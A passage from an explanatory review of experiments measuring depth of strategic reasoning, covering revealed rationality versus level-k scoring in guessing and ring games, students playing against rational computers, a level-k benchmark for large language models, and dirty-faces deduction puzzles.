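The process ends at 1 in all three games, after four rounds when p is 1/3, seven when p is 1/2 and eleven when p is 2/3. The Taiwanese scale stops at four, which is also the highest level a four-player ring game can measure. At p = 2/3, a player who guesses 20 therefore gets the same top score as one who guesses 1.

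### Two scores for a guess of 22

These limits lead to a scoring rule called revealed rationality. Let R¹ be the set of a player's choices that are a best response to *some* expectation about the others. For each higher k, let Rᵏ be the set of choices that are a best response to some expectation under which the others choose only from their own Rᵏ⁻¹. In these games, Rᵏ contains exactly the choices that survive k rounds of iterated elimination. A subject's revealed order is the highest k for which her choice is in Rᵏ, or zero if her choice is dominated.

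Level-k scoring asks instead which level would have made that exact choice. With level 0 averaging about 50, level k guesses 50 × pᵏ. At p = 2/3 the two rules compare like this:

| Score | Guesses that get it under revealed rationality | Guess under level-k |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68 to 100 | any number, at random |
| 1 | 46 to 67 | 33 |
| 2 | 31 to 45 | 22 |
| 3 | 21 to 30 | 15 |
| 4 | 1 to 20 | 10 |

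A guess of 22 is below 30 but above 20, so it survives three rounds of elimination but not four. Its score under revealed rationality is therefore three, while under level-k it is the level-2 guess.

The rules can assign different levels to the same choice because they start from different numbers. Elimination starts from 100, the highest number the other player could choose, and level-k reasoning starts from the number he would choose on average. A level-2 player takes two steps, but because she starts from a lower number, her choice falls below the limit for three steps of elimination.

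Revealed rationality has the advantage of requiring no assumption about level 0. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment by Burchardi and Penczynski in which people differed both in what they did as level-0 players and in what they expected of such players. If one subject starts from 50 and another from 70, a single step of reasoning takes them to 33 and 47. Level-k scoring has a label for 33 but not for 47. Revealed rationality gives both numbers a score, because it requires only that *some* reasonable expectation would justify them.

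Revealed rationality also gives a score to people who follow no known model. *Essays on Strategic Sophistication* (Zhao, 2021) describes an experiment by Fragiadakis and colleagues in which people played two-person guessing games and later tried to repeat their own guesses. Success suggests that a person was following some rule, but only 40% of those who succeeded fitted a known type. A level-k researcher has to leave the rest out or assign them to the nearest level. Revealed rationality would give them all a score, although it's not clear that the score would mean much for somebody whose rule had nothing to do with steps of reasoning.

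Revealed rationality has a further advantage when the opponent is a flawless computer. In the level-k model, every player thinks the others reason less far than she does, but subjects know from the instructions that this is false. Halevy, Hoelzemann and Kneeland (2025), in *Magic Mirror on the Wall, Who Is the Smartest One of All?*, treat a player who thinks her opponent can out-reason her as a case that may lie outside the iterative model, and they propose a way to detect such players. The case is easier under revealed rationality. Suppose a subject can manage three steps and knows the computer can manage more. She can still work out that it won't choose above 45, so she shouldn't choose above 30 herself, and she is assigned a level of at least three.

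The main weakness of the rule is that she may well get more than a three. If she knows only that the computer will pick a number from 1 to 45 and treats those numbers as equally likely, she expects 23 and guesses 15. That puts her in the top category and credits her with a step she never took. When p is 1/2, a subject who expects the other player to guess 2 will guess 1 after a single step and get the highest score available, as will someone who just likes small numbers.

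The size of this inflation depends on p. When p is 1/3, the level-1, level-2 and level-3 guesses are about 17, 6 and 2, and revealed rationality scores them as one, two and three, as level-k does. When p is 1/2 or 2/3, it scores each level one step higher. A subject who always reasons the same way can therefore seem to reason more deeply in some guessing games than in others. The Taiwanese experimenters later compared how well such rules predict behaviour in a different family of games.

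### Luck and mistakes

A subject who plays three guessing games may get three different scores, and the Taiwanese experimenters keep the lowest. They do this because kth-order rationality requires a person to *always* choose strategies that survive k rounds of elimination. A single choice that doesn't survive shows that she fails this requirement, even if her other choices do survive, since those may have been luck.

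Using the lowest score also happens to undo the inflation. Someone who makes the level-2 guess in all three games scores 3 when p = 1/2 or p = 2/3 but 2 when p = 1/3, so her final score is 2. Without the p = 1/3 game, it would be 3.

A subject is unlikely to do well under this rule by luck. If she picks numbers at random, she will score four in the p = 2/3 game one time in five. To score four in all three games, she would have to pick 20 or less, then 7 or less, then exactly 1, which happens about once in 7,000 attempts. She would score one or more in every game only 11% of the time.

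Mistakes distort the measured level much more. Suppose a subject can reason to any depth but makes a careless choice one time in twenty. She gets through three guessing games without a mistake 86% of the time and through the eight ring-game choices 66% of the time. The Taiwanese experimenters also report an overall score, which is the lower of a subject's scores in the two families of games. To score a four, she has to avoid a serious mistake in all eleven choices, which she does only 57% of the time. The payoffs also give her little reason to be careful. If the other player picks 1, guessing 22 at p = 2/3 earns about 15.7, compared with 19.9 for guessing 1, so a tired subject loses only about a fifth of her earnings.

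Kneeland's scoring is more lenient. It assigns a subject the order whose predicted pattern is closest to her eight choices, as long as no more than one choice differs from the pattern. Ties go to the lower order. Over 60% of Kneeland's subjects matched a pattern exactly, and over 90% matched one with at most one deviation.

Jin simulated 1,000 players of each order who made mistakes in 5% of their choices, and scored them by this method. It gave the right order to 94% of the first-order players but only 84% of the fourth-order ones. Most of the remaining fourth-order players were classified as third-order or second-order, and almost none of the lower-order players were classified too high. A single mistake can make a fourth-order player look third-order. She should choose a and then c as player 1, but if she chooses a twice, she matches the third-order pattern perfectly. If she chooses a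 and then b, she is one choice away from both patterns, and the method breaks the tie by assigning her the lower order.

Allowing two deviations identifies more of the real reasoners but also counts more guessers as reasoners. In Jin's simulation, it raised the share of purely random players who scored one or more from 6% to 24%. Jin's own subjects needed the extra allowance, because 17% of them with the first pair of games and 35% with the second found the dominant choice as player 4 but fitted no pattern even with one deviation allowed. Haste may explain some of this, since Jin's subjects had at most 60 seconds for each game, while Kneeland's had to wait 90 seconds before they could choose.

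### Games in which every level chooses differently

If two levels lead to the same choice, no scoring rule can separate them. Zhang and Sarkar (2026) state this as a formal requirement in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*. Each level above 0 chooses the best response to the choice of the level below it, and a game can measure depth up to level K only if the choices from level 0 to level K are all different.

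A bargaining game can fail to reveal a player's level of reasoning. Suppose two players each claim part of a pool of ten items, and they get what they claimed only if the claims total no more than ten. A level 0 player claims seven. A level 1 player claims the remaining three, and a level 2 player, expecting the other player to claim three, claims seven again. A claim of seven could therefore come from somebody who hasn't thought at all or from somebody who has thought two steps ahead.

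The 11–20 game, which Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein introduced in 2012, is much better for this purpose. Two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receive that amount. A player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets an extra 20 shekels. Someone who ignores the other player asks for 20, so a level 1 player asks for 19, level 2 for 18, and so on down to level 9, who asks for 11. Each step only requires subtracting one. Jin reports that subjects still mostly used no more than three steps, and that Arad and Rubinstein took this as evidence that people were limited by their beliefs rather than by difficulty in thinking.

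Revealed rationality cannot measure levels of reasoning in this game, although the game separates the other model's levels very well. Every number from 11 to 20 is the best response to some number (20 is the best response to 11, because nobody can ask for 10), so no choice can ever be eliminated. The equilibrium is also mixed, which makes a flawless computer a poor opponent.

Zhang and Sarkar adapted the 11–20 game to test large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. They changed the numbers because the models' training data may have included the original game and its published solution. In their version, players choose a number from 50 to 70 and get a bonus of 24 for being exactly two below the other player, or 8 for being exactly one below. The choice that marks each level of reasoning drops by two, from 70 at level 0 to 50 at level 10.

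A player can also get these answers without reasoning about anyone, by noticing the first step and continuing to subtract two. To detect this, Zhang and Sarkar designed a game in which five players in a ring each choose a number from 1 to 20. Players earn the number they choose, plus 10 if it is exactly three below their left neighbour's and plus 3 if it is exactly seven above their right neighbour's. Levels 0 to 3 choose 20, 17, 14 and 11. Level 4 chooses 18, which earns 21 with the smaller bonus, whereas a player who just kept subtracting three would choose 8, which earns 18 with the larger one. The sequence continues 15, 12, 19, 16, 13 and returns to 20 at level 10.

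The requirement matters because a player who answers 20 could be at level 10 or level 0. The models gave this answer in 230 of the 320 cases where level 10 was correct, and Zhang and Sarkar left all 320 trials out of their accuracy figures.

They tested Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 27B, DeepSeek v4 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the two games above and in two others, an auction and a game of dividing a prize. Each model read a description of an opponent at one of levels 0 to 9 and had to play one level higher. The first three models made exactly the right choice in 71% to 93% of trials, depending on the game. Sonnet did so in only 41% to 54%, but it was within one level of the right choice at least 91% of the time. In its written reasoning, Sonnet worked out each best response correctly but went through the wrong number of them.

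Sonnet's errors began when the correct level rose from 4 to 5, which may reflect a limit on its depth of reasoning or a change in the wording of the descriptions at the same point. For opponents at levels 0 to 3, the description explained in ordinary language how sophisticated the opponent was, in sentences such as "They assume you are a basic strategist". From level 4 onwards, it gave the opponent's level as a number and explained what levels are. Zhang and Sarkar acknowledge that their design can't separate the effect of wording from that of depth.

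The pattern of errors makes the wording the more likely cause. A model that had reached its limit should have stayed at one level as its opponents went deeper. Sonnet went deeper as they did but remained one step short, as it would if it had read "Level 6" and played the level-6 choice instead of the best response to it. The researchers could have checked this by describing the shallow opponents in both ways.

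When the models saw 30 of the opponent's past choices instead of a description, the results varied much more between games. Even with the most consistent set of past choices, accuracy was 81% to 91% in the modified 11–20 game, 55% to 66% in the ring, 10% to 18% in the auction and below 3% in the game of dividing a prize. The levels were distinguishable in all four games, so a researcher could infer a level from almost any correct choice. But the same model would have looked like a strong reasoner in one game and a very weak one in another.

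## Ring games and guessing games against fully rational computers

Chen and colleagues had the same students play ring games and guessing games against fully rational computers and against recorded human choices. If doubts about other people keep some students from reasoning as deeply as they can, those students should score higher against the computers.

The experiment took place at National Taiwan University between August 2020 and January 2021, with 299 students. Computer crashes spoiled the data of six, leaving 293. Each student made the eight ring-game choices against one kind of opponent and then against the other, and afterwards did the same with three guessing games. About half played against the computers first. The students didn't learn any results until the end.

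In each ring game, students started as player 1, who needs the longest chain of reasoning, and finished as player 4, who needs only one step. The opposite order would have led them through the elimination one round at a time. They had three minutes for each choice, and nobody ran out of time. A session lasted about 140 minutes, and students earned NT$430 on average (about $15). Part of their earnings came from one ring-game round and one guessing round picked at random.

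### Where the recorded choices came from

The recorded choices came from other students playing against the computers, which probably narrowed the gap between the two conditions. They also make a low score hard to interpret, because the best response to them was often not the equilibrium choice. In the first ring game, only 41% of students made the equilibrium choice as player 2 against the computers, so a player 1 facing those choices earned more on average from the secure action. Chen and colleagues worked out the best responses for every position. A student who forecast the recorded choices perfectly would have made the equilibrium choice as players 4 and 3 in both games, but as players 2 and 1 only in the second game. The scoring rule would have put her at the second order.

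She would have scored slightly higher in the guessing games. A player's earnings fall by the same amount for each unit of distance from her target, so her best guess is the multiplier times the median of the recorded guesses. The medians were 30, 12 and 21 for multipliers of 2/3, 1/3 and 1/2, which gives guesses of 20, 4 and 10 or 11. Those guesses score four, three and three, and her score for the guessing games is the lowest of these, three. With unlimited capacity and perfect foresight, she would have scored two overall against the recorded choices and four against the computers, without thinking any harder about the computers.

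Fifteen students made exactly the ring-game choices that earned the most against the recorded players, which gave them a score of two. Eleven of them scored three or four against the computers. This is a small group, but the results fit the idea that some people who look like shallow reasoners have simply judged their opponents well.

### How much deeper students reasoned

In the ring games, almost everyone made the dominant choice as player 4, whatever the opponent. In the other positions, the share of students who made the equilibrium choice in both games was 10 to 15 percentage points higher against the computers. The table also shows how many chose the secure action in both games.

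| Position | Steps needed | Equilibrium, against computers | Equilibrium, against recorded choices | Secure, against computers | Secure, against recorded choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 4 | 1 | 99% | 98% | same choice | same choice |
| Player 3 | 2 | 59% | 48% | 14% | 17% |
| Player 2 | 3 | 37% | 23% | 35% | 33% |
| Player 1 | 4 | 30% | 17% | 38% | 44% |

In the guessing games, the share of students who guessed 1, the equilibrium, was 13 to 16 percentage points higher against the computers than against the recorded choices. The average guess differed much less. With a multiplier of 2/3, for example, it was 28.8 against the computers and 32.3 against the recorded choices.

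The revealed rationality scores were as follows:

| Order | Ring games, computers | Ring games, recorded choices | Guessing games, computers | Guessing games, recorded choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 2% | 15% | 13% |
| 1 | 41% | 50% | 38% | 48% |
| 2 | 25% | 27% | 11% | 19% |
| 3 | 9% | 6% | 6% | 4% |
| 4 | 25% | 15% | 30% | 16% |

The share of students with the top score in the guessing games was therefore almost twice as high against the computers. But Chen and colleagues write that around 70% of students remained below the third order overall, and the figure from their own counts is higher, at 227 of 293, or 77%. The overall score is strict because it is the lower of a student's two scores. In each family of games alone, about two-thirds of students were below the third order against the computers.

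Playing against computers also didn't produce deeper reasoning than earlier experiments had found. In Kneeland's experiment, where people played each other, 44% of subjects reached at least the third order in ring games. In Taiwan, only 34% did so against fully rational computers. But Kneeland's scoring was more lenient, and the changed payoffs in Taiwan made the equilibrium rows less attractive. The gap between the two conditions in Taiwan is evidence about subjects' beliefs, but the measured depth of reasoning depends heavily on the payoffs.

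Order zero was also rarer in the Taiwanese ring games than in Kneeland's experiment. Chen and colleagues suggest that fairness or spite may lead to some choices that look irrational when people play each other, whereas no student's choice in Taiwan could affect anyone else's pay. They add that the difference may just reflect who took part.

### Who scored higher

According to Chen and colleagues, 85% of students had an overall score at least as high against the computers as against the recorded choices. This sounds more impressive than it is, because it includes everyone whose score stayed the same. The scores for each family of games separate the ties:

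| Score against computers, compared with recorded choices | Ring games | Guessing games |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | 103 students (35%) | 83 (28%) |
| Same | 140 (48%) | 167 (57%) |
| Lower | 50 (17%) | 43 (15%) |

If capacity limits a person's level and the computers bring out that full capacity, nobody should score lower against them. The students who did must have made mistakes, guessed, lost interest, or learned something between the two conditions. Mistakes alone should raise about as many scores as they lower. Subtracting the number of students who scored lower from the number who scored higher leaves 53 in the ring games and 40 in the guessing games, or 18% and 14% of the sample. This is only a rough estimate of how many people the computers affected, but it is close to the rise in equilibrium choices. The increase in scores against the computers was statistically significant in both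 families of games.

In the guessing games, the main change against the computers was that more students went all the way to 1. When Chen and colleagues removed all the guesses of 1, the remaining guesses no longer differed significantly between the two conditions for any of the three multipliers. Of the 44 students who reached the top score only against the computers, 18 had scored one and 20 had scored two against the recorded choices. There is little sign that other students moved from one step to two, or from two to three, as some should have if the computers had freed students at every depth from their doubts.

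Chen and colleagues conclude that the deeper reasoning came mainly from students whom the computers prompted to reason as far as they could. That seems right for the students who reached 1, but it also suggests that reaching 1 depends less on counting steps than on seeing where they lead. Someone who notices that each round of elimination lowers the limit can skip the arithmetic and write 1. A score of four would then mean that the person has solved the game, not that they reasoned exactly one step further than someone who scored three.

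The test on the remaining guesses is inconclusive because it compares different groups of people. It excludes the students who switched to 1 from the computer condition but keeps them in the other one. If those students also guessed fairly low against the recorded choices, excluding them would make the remaining guesses against the computers higher and could hide a small improvement by everyone else.

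### Choosing the secure action

Students chose the secure action more often when they faced a longer chain of reasoning. Against the computers, 14% chose it in both games when playing as player 3, and 38% did when playing as player 1. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that people who are unsure what others will do avoid the worst possible payoff.

Telling people that they face a fully rational computer can remove that uncertainty only if they can follow the reasoning to the end. A student who knows what player 4 will do, and so what to choose as player 3, may not know what a perfect reasoner would choose as player 2. When they faced computers, 42% of students who scored two in the ring games chose secure actions in both of the positions they couldn't solve, compared with 24% when they faced recorded choices. For students who scored one, the figures were 25% and 20%.

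This doesn't contradict the table of choices, in which fewer students chose the secure action as player 1 against the computers. Some students who had chosen it against the recorded players switched to the equilibrium. Those who didn't solve the whole game were more likely to be consistently cautious.

Students may also have chosen the secure action for reasons other than caution. In these games, it is the best response to a neighbour who picks at random. For players 1 and 2, it is also the best response to a neighbour who picks the secure action. A student who chose it may have wanted to avoid a zero, treated the computer as random because she couldn't predict it, or expected the computer to be cautious. The choices don't distinguish between these reasons.

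### Reflection, looking ahead and memory

The students also took three tests of ability. The Cognitive Reflection Test has three questions, each with an obvious answer that is wrong. In the best known, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs five. In the memory test, students repeated strings of digits that grew in length from three to thirteen.

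The third test measured whether students looked ahead. A student chose up or down, chance made a move, and then she chose again before chance settled the prize. Down was her best first move if she anticipated her own later choice, but up looked better if she treated every prize as equally likely. She played alone, so beliefs about other people couldn't affect her answer.

Chen and colleagues estimated how much each test result added to a student's score in the games, holding the other two constant:

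| Test result | Ring games, computers | Ring games, recorded choices | Guessing games, computers | Guessing games, recorded choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each correct reflection answer | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Choosing down in the look-ahead task | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Each extra string of digits remembered | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

In the guessing games against computers, a student who got all three reflection questions right scored about 1.7 orders higher than one who got none right, other things equal. Memory made no detectable difference. This is a little surprising, since holding a chain of beliefs in mind would seem to need memory, and Devetag and Warglien had found a link earlier. Perhaps the chains were short enough for nearly everyone to remember. The students could also see the payoffs while they chose.

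The links with reflection and looking ahead are stronger against the computers, as one would expect if the computers remove differences in belief and leave differences in ability. But the gaps between the two conditions are about as large as the standard errors of the estimates, so they are weak evidence. Together, the three tests explain only 10% of the variation in ring-game scores against the computers and 18% in the guessing games. Much of the rest is probably noise, since a single careless choice can easily lower a score.

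### Why use two steps against an opponent with no limit?

To treat a score against the computers as a measure of capacity, one has to assume that people reason as far as they can when they face a flawless opponent. In the notation of Georganas and colleagues, this means

k(γ, computer) = c(γ).

Many students scored higher against the computers than against the recorded choices, so some of them must have been reasoning below capacity against the recorded choices. The results don't establish that these students reached capacity against the computers.

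The assumption may not hold for a student who can take two steps of reasoning and knows that the computer can take any number. Against a person who takes one step, she can use her second step to work out exactly what to do. But she knows that two steps won't be enough to predict the computer's choice, so she may see no reason to take them. She could instead guess, play safe, or treat the computer as random.

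Chen and colleagues reply that a player who can reason only two steps can still use them, because she knows that the computer's choice survives one round of elimination. In the guessing game with a multiplier of 1/2, the computer won't pick a number above 50, so she shouldn't pick one above 25. Her revealed rationality score is then at least two.

This answers part of the objection by showing that a student who uses both steps will get credit for them, even if she can't predict the computer. But it assumes that she works out the limit of 50 and then responds to it, and the rest of the objection is that she might not make that effort.

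The money at stake gave students little reason to try hard. The computer picks 1, so a guess of 50 earns 10.1 points and a guess of 25 earns 15.1, a difference of NT$20. Only one of the six guessing rounds counted for pay, so the second step, from 50 to 25, was worth about 11 US cents on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that people might put in less effort against a computer they consider unbeatable, as in the board game Go. Giving up should be less tempting in the guessing game, because a player earns more for each unit she gets closer to the target, whereas a weaker Go player loses whatever she does.

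The scores suggest that few students gave up on reasoning about the computers. In the ring games, only eight students who reached the third or fourth order against the recorded choices were at the first order against the computers, while 29 showed the reverse pattern. A student who treated the computers as random would have made the dominant choice as player 4 and chosen the secure action everywhere else. Thirty students did this against the computers and 29 did it against the recorded choices. If flawless opponents had often made students give up, clearly more should have played this way against the computers. Some students may still have given up in both conditions, because the recorded players had faced the same difficult problem.

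The reply also guarantees only a minimum score, so a student's score against the computers can be above her capacity as well as below it.

### People who trust a rational opponent but cannot predict him

A player may know that her opponent is rational and still be unable to predict what he will do. The level-k model doesn't account for such players, because it assumes that people can always work out what they expect their opponents to choose. Halevy and colleagues looked for them by having people play two games and measuring how much each game was worth to them. The opponents were human and had made their choices in earlier sessions.

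In the first game, the subject picks a row and the opponent picks a column. Each cell lists the subject's payoff and then the opponent's, in Canadian dollars.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0, 12 | 12, 14 | 13, 12 | 11, 8 |
| b | 4, 0 | 14, 0 | 0, 16 | 6, 4 |
| c | 10, 16 | 0, 5 | 11, 0 | 12, 0 |
| d | 13, 7 | 8, 11 | 6, 10 | 0, 12 |

An opponent who looks only at his own payoffs will pick C, which has the highest average and also offers him 16. If the row player expects C, she should pick a. If he expects a, he should pick B, and if she expects B, she should pick b. His best response to b is C again, so however many steps they reason, she picks a or b and he picks B or C. Anyone who reasons this way can expect more than $12 from the game. Row a pays 12 or 13 as long as he picks B or C, and if she is certain of B, she can pick b and get 14.

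A player who knows only that her opponent is rational can't rule out any of his four choices, since each is his best response to one of her rows. If she thinks the four choices are equally likely, her best row is still a, but it is now worth only $9 on average.

In the second game, the opponent has a dominant choice. She has three rows, and her best response to his dominant choice pays exactly $12. She needs to know only that he is rational. A person who can model her opponent should therefore value the first game more. If she values the second game at least as highly, she is reasoning in a way that the level-k model and related models don't allow. The prediction holds for any attitude to risk, except some extreme ones that hardly appear in the data. It also holds if she thinks the opponent may sometimes pick at random, because this makes the second game less attractive too.

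Halevy and colleagues ran the experiment online in April 2020 with 235 students at the University of Toronto. Each student chose a row in every game, once for an undergraduate opponent and once for an economics Ph.D. student. To discourage hasty answers, the program locked the choice buttons for at least three minutes per game and opponent. The students could write notes on their reasoning. Then they chose repeatedly between playing the game with the row they had picked and taking a sure amount, which rose from $8 to $14 in steps of 25 cents. The amount at which a student switched from the game to the sure payment gave her valuation.

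The main analysis uses 343 pairs of valuations from students who made the right choice in the second game. In 189 of them (55%), the student valued the second game at least as much as the first, which the level-k model and related models predict nobody should do. The share was 63.5% among those who valued the second game at $12 or $12.25, and so must have been confident that the opponent would make his dominant choice.

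The students' choices alone would not have revealed the problem. In 71% of the 343 cases, the student picked row a in the first game. Row a is a good choice both for someone who reasons step by step and for someone who has no idea what the opponent will do, so only the valuations distinguish the two.

The share would also be about half if students valued the games haphazardly, so it needs careful interpretation. Some students may have valued both games slightly above $12 and appeared to value them equally only because the amounts rose in 25-cent steps. This could apply to at most 29 of the 189 cases, and counting all of them as consistent with the model would lower the share to 47%. The rise to 63.5% is partly automatic because it comes from excluding students who put a low value on the second game.

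Pure noise doesn't fit the data well, though. Of the 144 students who qualified for the analysis against both opponents, 71.5% ranked the games the same way both times, whereas unrelated rankings would have matched only about half the time. Students who wrote that the opponent was predictable in the first game preferred that game in 42% of cases, compared with 26% for those whose notes didn't say so. Halevy and colleagues also included two control games that kept the student's payoffs from the second game and changed only the opponent's. After they used these games to adjust for a preference for small games or simple equilibria, the share was about half.

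It is less clear that these students thought their opponents were cleverer than themselves. If they had, more of them should have fallen outside the model against Ph.D. students than against undergraduates, but 12.5% did so only against Ph.D. students and 16% only against undergraduates. In a 2021 draft, Halevy and colleagues wrote that the effect of the opponent's type on valuations surprised them because they had expected the second game to become relatively more attractive against a Ph.D. student. The students may have found the first game hard to think through whoever the opponent was, as one wrote that "my head is hurting from this back-and-forth thinking".

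The second game offers some support for the reply by Chen and colleagues. In 76% of the choices with consistent valuations, students picked the row that is best against the opponent's dominant choice. Many of them couldn't predict a rational opponent in the first game but still used his rationality when it was enough to determine their best choice. Finding that row took only one round of elimination, and the program showed the opponent's payoffs in a separate table that made his dominant choice easy to see. In Taiwan, 59% of students playing against the computers managed the same step in the role of player 3, but only 34% also made the right choices as player 2, which required another round of elimination.

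## Deduction puzzles and race games against flawless computers

A student who gets lost in a ring game or a guessing game can still pick a safe action or a low number, so the experimenter may learn little about how far she reasoned. If she gets lost in the deduction puzzles and race games below, she will usually give a wrong answer or lose. Experimenters in Adelaide and Leipzig paired people with flawless computers in these tasks, and they disagree about how much players' doubts about other people matter.

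### Working out whether you are marked

The puzzle comes from the mathematician J. E. Littlewood, and Chan (2007) quotes his version in *Iterative Rationality in the Dirty Faces Game*. Three ladies with dirty faces are laughing at each other in a railway carriage. One of them wonders why the second doesn't realise that the third is laughing at her, and suddenly sees that her own face must be dirty too.

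Experimenters usually replace the dirt with red and white hats or with letters. Each player is either marked or unmarked and can see everyone's mark except her own. A referee announces that at least one player is marked, then asks all the players at once whether they are marked, are unmarked or cannot yet know. They hear each other's answers, and the referee repeats the question until everyone has worked out whether she is marked.

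If Ann sees no marks, she must be the marked player, and she can say so immediately. This takes one step of reasoning.

Now suppose that only Ann and Bob are marked. Ann sees Bob's mark, so she can't tell from the announcement whether she is marked too. Bob has the same problem, and both answer that they cannot know. But if Ann were unmarked, Bob would have seen no marks and known at once that he was marked. Ann can therefore conclude that she is marked, and she says so when the referee asks again. Bob reasons the same way and also says that he is marked. Ann needs two steps to reach this conclusion, and she would also have needed two to conclude that she was unmarked if Bob had identified himself the first time.

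If a player who sees two marks is unmarked, the two marked players are in the position of Ann and Bob, and both will identify themselves at the second question. If they don't, she must be marked as well. In general, if a player who sees r marks is unmarked, each of the r marked players sees r − 1 marks and will speak up at question r. She therefore knows whether she is marked at question r + 1, after r + 1 steps.

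The announcement is necessary even when there are two marks and everyone can already see at least one. Without it, Ann could learn nothing from Bob's first answer, because he wouldn't have known that he was marked even if he had seen no marks.

### What one unreliable player does to the chain

Ann's conclusion depends on Bob. Suppose she starts out thinking that she is as likely to be marked as not, and that Bob has a chance e of failing to speak up when he sees no marks. After he answers that he cannot know, the probability that she is marked is

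1 / (1 + e).

She can be certain of her answer if Bob never makes mistakes, but if he fails to make the deduction one time in five, the probability that she is right is only 83%. In longer chains of reasoning, she also has to trust the other players to trust each other. Someone who still answers "I cannot know" to the second question may therefore have followed the logic but doubted that Bob did.

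Badly chosen payoffs can also break the chain of reasoning. In Roberto Weber's experiment with human players, a player who had worked out that she was marked earned just as much by waiting as by announcing it. Chan points out that the game then has several equilibria, because a player who says nothing may know that she is marked. To avoid this, Chan made the payoffs shrink with every round.

Bayer and Renou gave each subject three computer partners. They didn't explain that these flawless computers also assumed everyone else would answer correctly, because they feared that this would confuse some subjects and teach others how to solve the puzzle. This leaves a small gap in the instructions, because a subject who sees two marks and hears no announcement might think that the computers are logical but don't assume the same of each other. She would have no such doubt if she were unmarked, because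 the marked computers would identify themselves.

Bayer and Renou also ended each puzzle at the subject's first mistake, because the computers would otherwise draw false conclusions from it. Suppose she is the only marked player but answers that she cannot know. Each computer sees only her mark and treats her answer as correct, so it infers that she must have seen a mark on it. All three computers would then announce that they are marked. She could see that they are not, and might conclude that the program was faulty or that the experimenters had lied to her.

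### Seven puzzles in Adelaide

A subject playing with three computers can face seven situations. If she sees no marks, she must be marked, but if she sees one, two or three, she may be marked or unmarked. In their 2007 experiment, Bayer and Renou gave 94 people all seven puzzles, from easiest to hardest, without feedback. Each person started with 17.50 Australian dollars and lost 2.50 for every mistake.

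Everyone solved the one-step puzzle. Bayer and Renou estimated that subjects were 33 percentage points less likely to solve two-step puzzles, and 57 points less likely to solve either three-step or four-step puzzles. They gave each subject one step for solving the easiest puzzle and half a step for every other puzzle she solved. The median score was 2 and the mean was 2.27.

Success didn't fall between three steps and four, as it should have if people differed only in how long a chain they could follow. Bayer and Renou suggest that people who can take three steps have understood the pattern. A player can count the marks she sees and answer "I cannot know" that many times. If the marked players have then identified themselves, she is unmarked, and otherwise she is marked. Someone who has found this rule could solve a puzzle with fifty players without forming fifty nested thoughts. As in the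 Taiwanese guessing games, the top score may therefore not be a count of reasoning steps.

*Logical Omniscience at the Laboratory* (Bayer and Renou, 2016) reports a larger study of 249 people and calls the 2007 experiment a pilot. Subjects did so well in the first sessions that Bayer and Renou had to get more cash from the bank. The success rates were 99% on one-step puzzles, 75% on two-step, 44% on three-step and 40% on four-step. The number of three-step puzzles a person solved was more closely correlated with the number of four-step puzzles they solved (0.64) than with the number of two-step puzzles (0.42), as one would expect if three-step and four-step puzzles require the same insight.

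In Bayer and Renou's second paper of 2016, *Logical abilities and behavior in strategic-form games*, 154 people solved 100% of the one-step puzzles, 56% of the two-step puzzles, 27% of the three-step puzzles and 26% of the four-step puzzles. Each person's score was the number of steps that best predicted which puzzles they would solve. About 53% scored one, 24% two, 6% three and 18% four.

Bayer and Renou give two possible reasons why four steps were more common than three. Some people may have seen the pattern, and the top category also includes everyone who could have taken five or more steps. The second reason would be enough to explain the result only if depth had a long, flat tail, with about as many people stopping at five or six steps as at three.

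The top category also makes the average hard to interpret. The mean score in this sample is about 1.9. It would have been 2.9 if the puzzles had gone up to ten steps and the people with the top score had solved them all, even though nobody would have been better at reasoning.

Some people worked out the method during the session. In the larger study, 129 people got only one puzzle, and they did worse than people who got the same puzzle in a series. People who played the whole series twice did better the second time, even without feedback. The stopping rule may have helped them, because a subject who answered "I cannot know" just before the puzzle ended could infer that she could have known. In the sessions without feedback, subjects made this mistake 40 times in the first series, and in 19 of those cases they solved the same puzzle in the second. Announcing a colour ended the puzzle whether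 it was right or wrong, so subjects who announced the wrong colour got no such clue, and they corrected themselves in only 10 of 49 cases.

### Half a step more, compared with what?

In 2007, Bayer and Renou concluded that people reason about half a step further when they don't have to doubt the other players. Nobody in their experiment solved the puzzles with other people, so the half step is the difference between their own participants' average and the one to two steps that other researchers had found, often in quite different games. The gain also depends on the sample, since the 154 people in the later study would have averaged about 2.1 on the 2007 scale.

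The larger study uses a closer comparison, *The Dirty Faces Game Revisited* (Bayer and Chan, 2009), in which people played a similar game in groups of three, with payoffs that shrank as they waited.

| Steps needed | Correct with other people | Correct with computers (estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.7% | 99.7% |
| 2 | 39.7% | 81.3% |
| 3 | 19.1% | 43.9% |

Bayer and Renou take this as a sign that many of the mistakes in games with people came from doubts about the other players. They also warn that the experiments are difficult to compare, and the first row of the table shows why. A player who sees no marks doesn't need to trust anyone, so the eight-point gap there must come from some other difference between the experiments. For example, the computer figures come from a sample in which some people got feedback or solved the same puzzles twice.

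Still, such differences are unlikely to explain the whole 42-point gap at two steps. Bayer and Chan also concluded that a considerable share of the mistakes in their games came from a lack of common knowledge that everyone was rational. But they didn't find this effect in two-player games, which is odd because a player who sees one mark depends on the other player's reasoning there too.

In the study with 154 people, the subjects solved the puzzles and then played twelve games against each other, with three choices per player. Bayer and Renou estimated that the share who played like level-2 players was 3% among people with a puzzle score of one, 18% among those with a score of two, and 40% among those with a higher score. They found no equilibrium players, even among the people who had solved the hardest puzzles. Not playing the equilibrium was sensible, since an equilibrium player would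 have earned less than 90% as much as somebody who forecast the others perfectly, while a level-2 player would have earned 99% as much.

So good reasoners played at a lower level than their puzzle scores would suggest, as they should if they expected little of the others. But when Bayer and Renou told some subjects how many puzzles their opponent had solved, it didn't change how they played. This information probably should have changed their play if expectations about the opponent had been holding them back.

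### Racing to a target number

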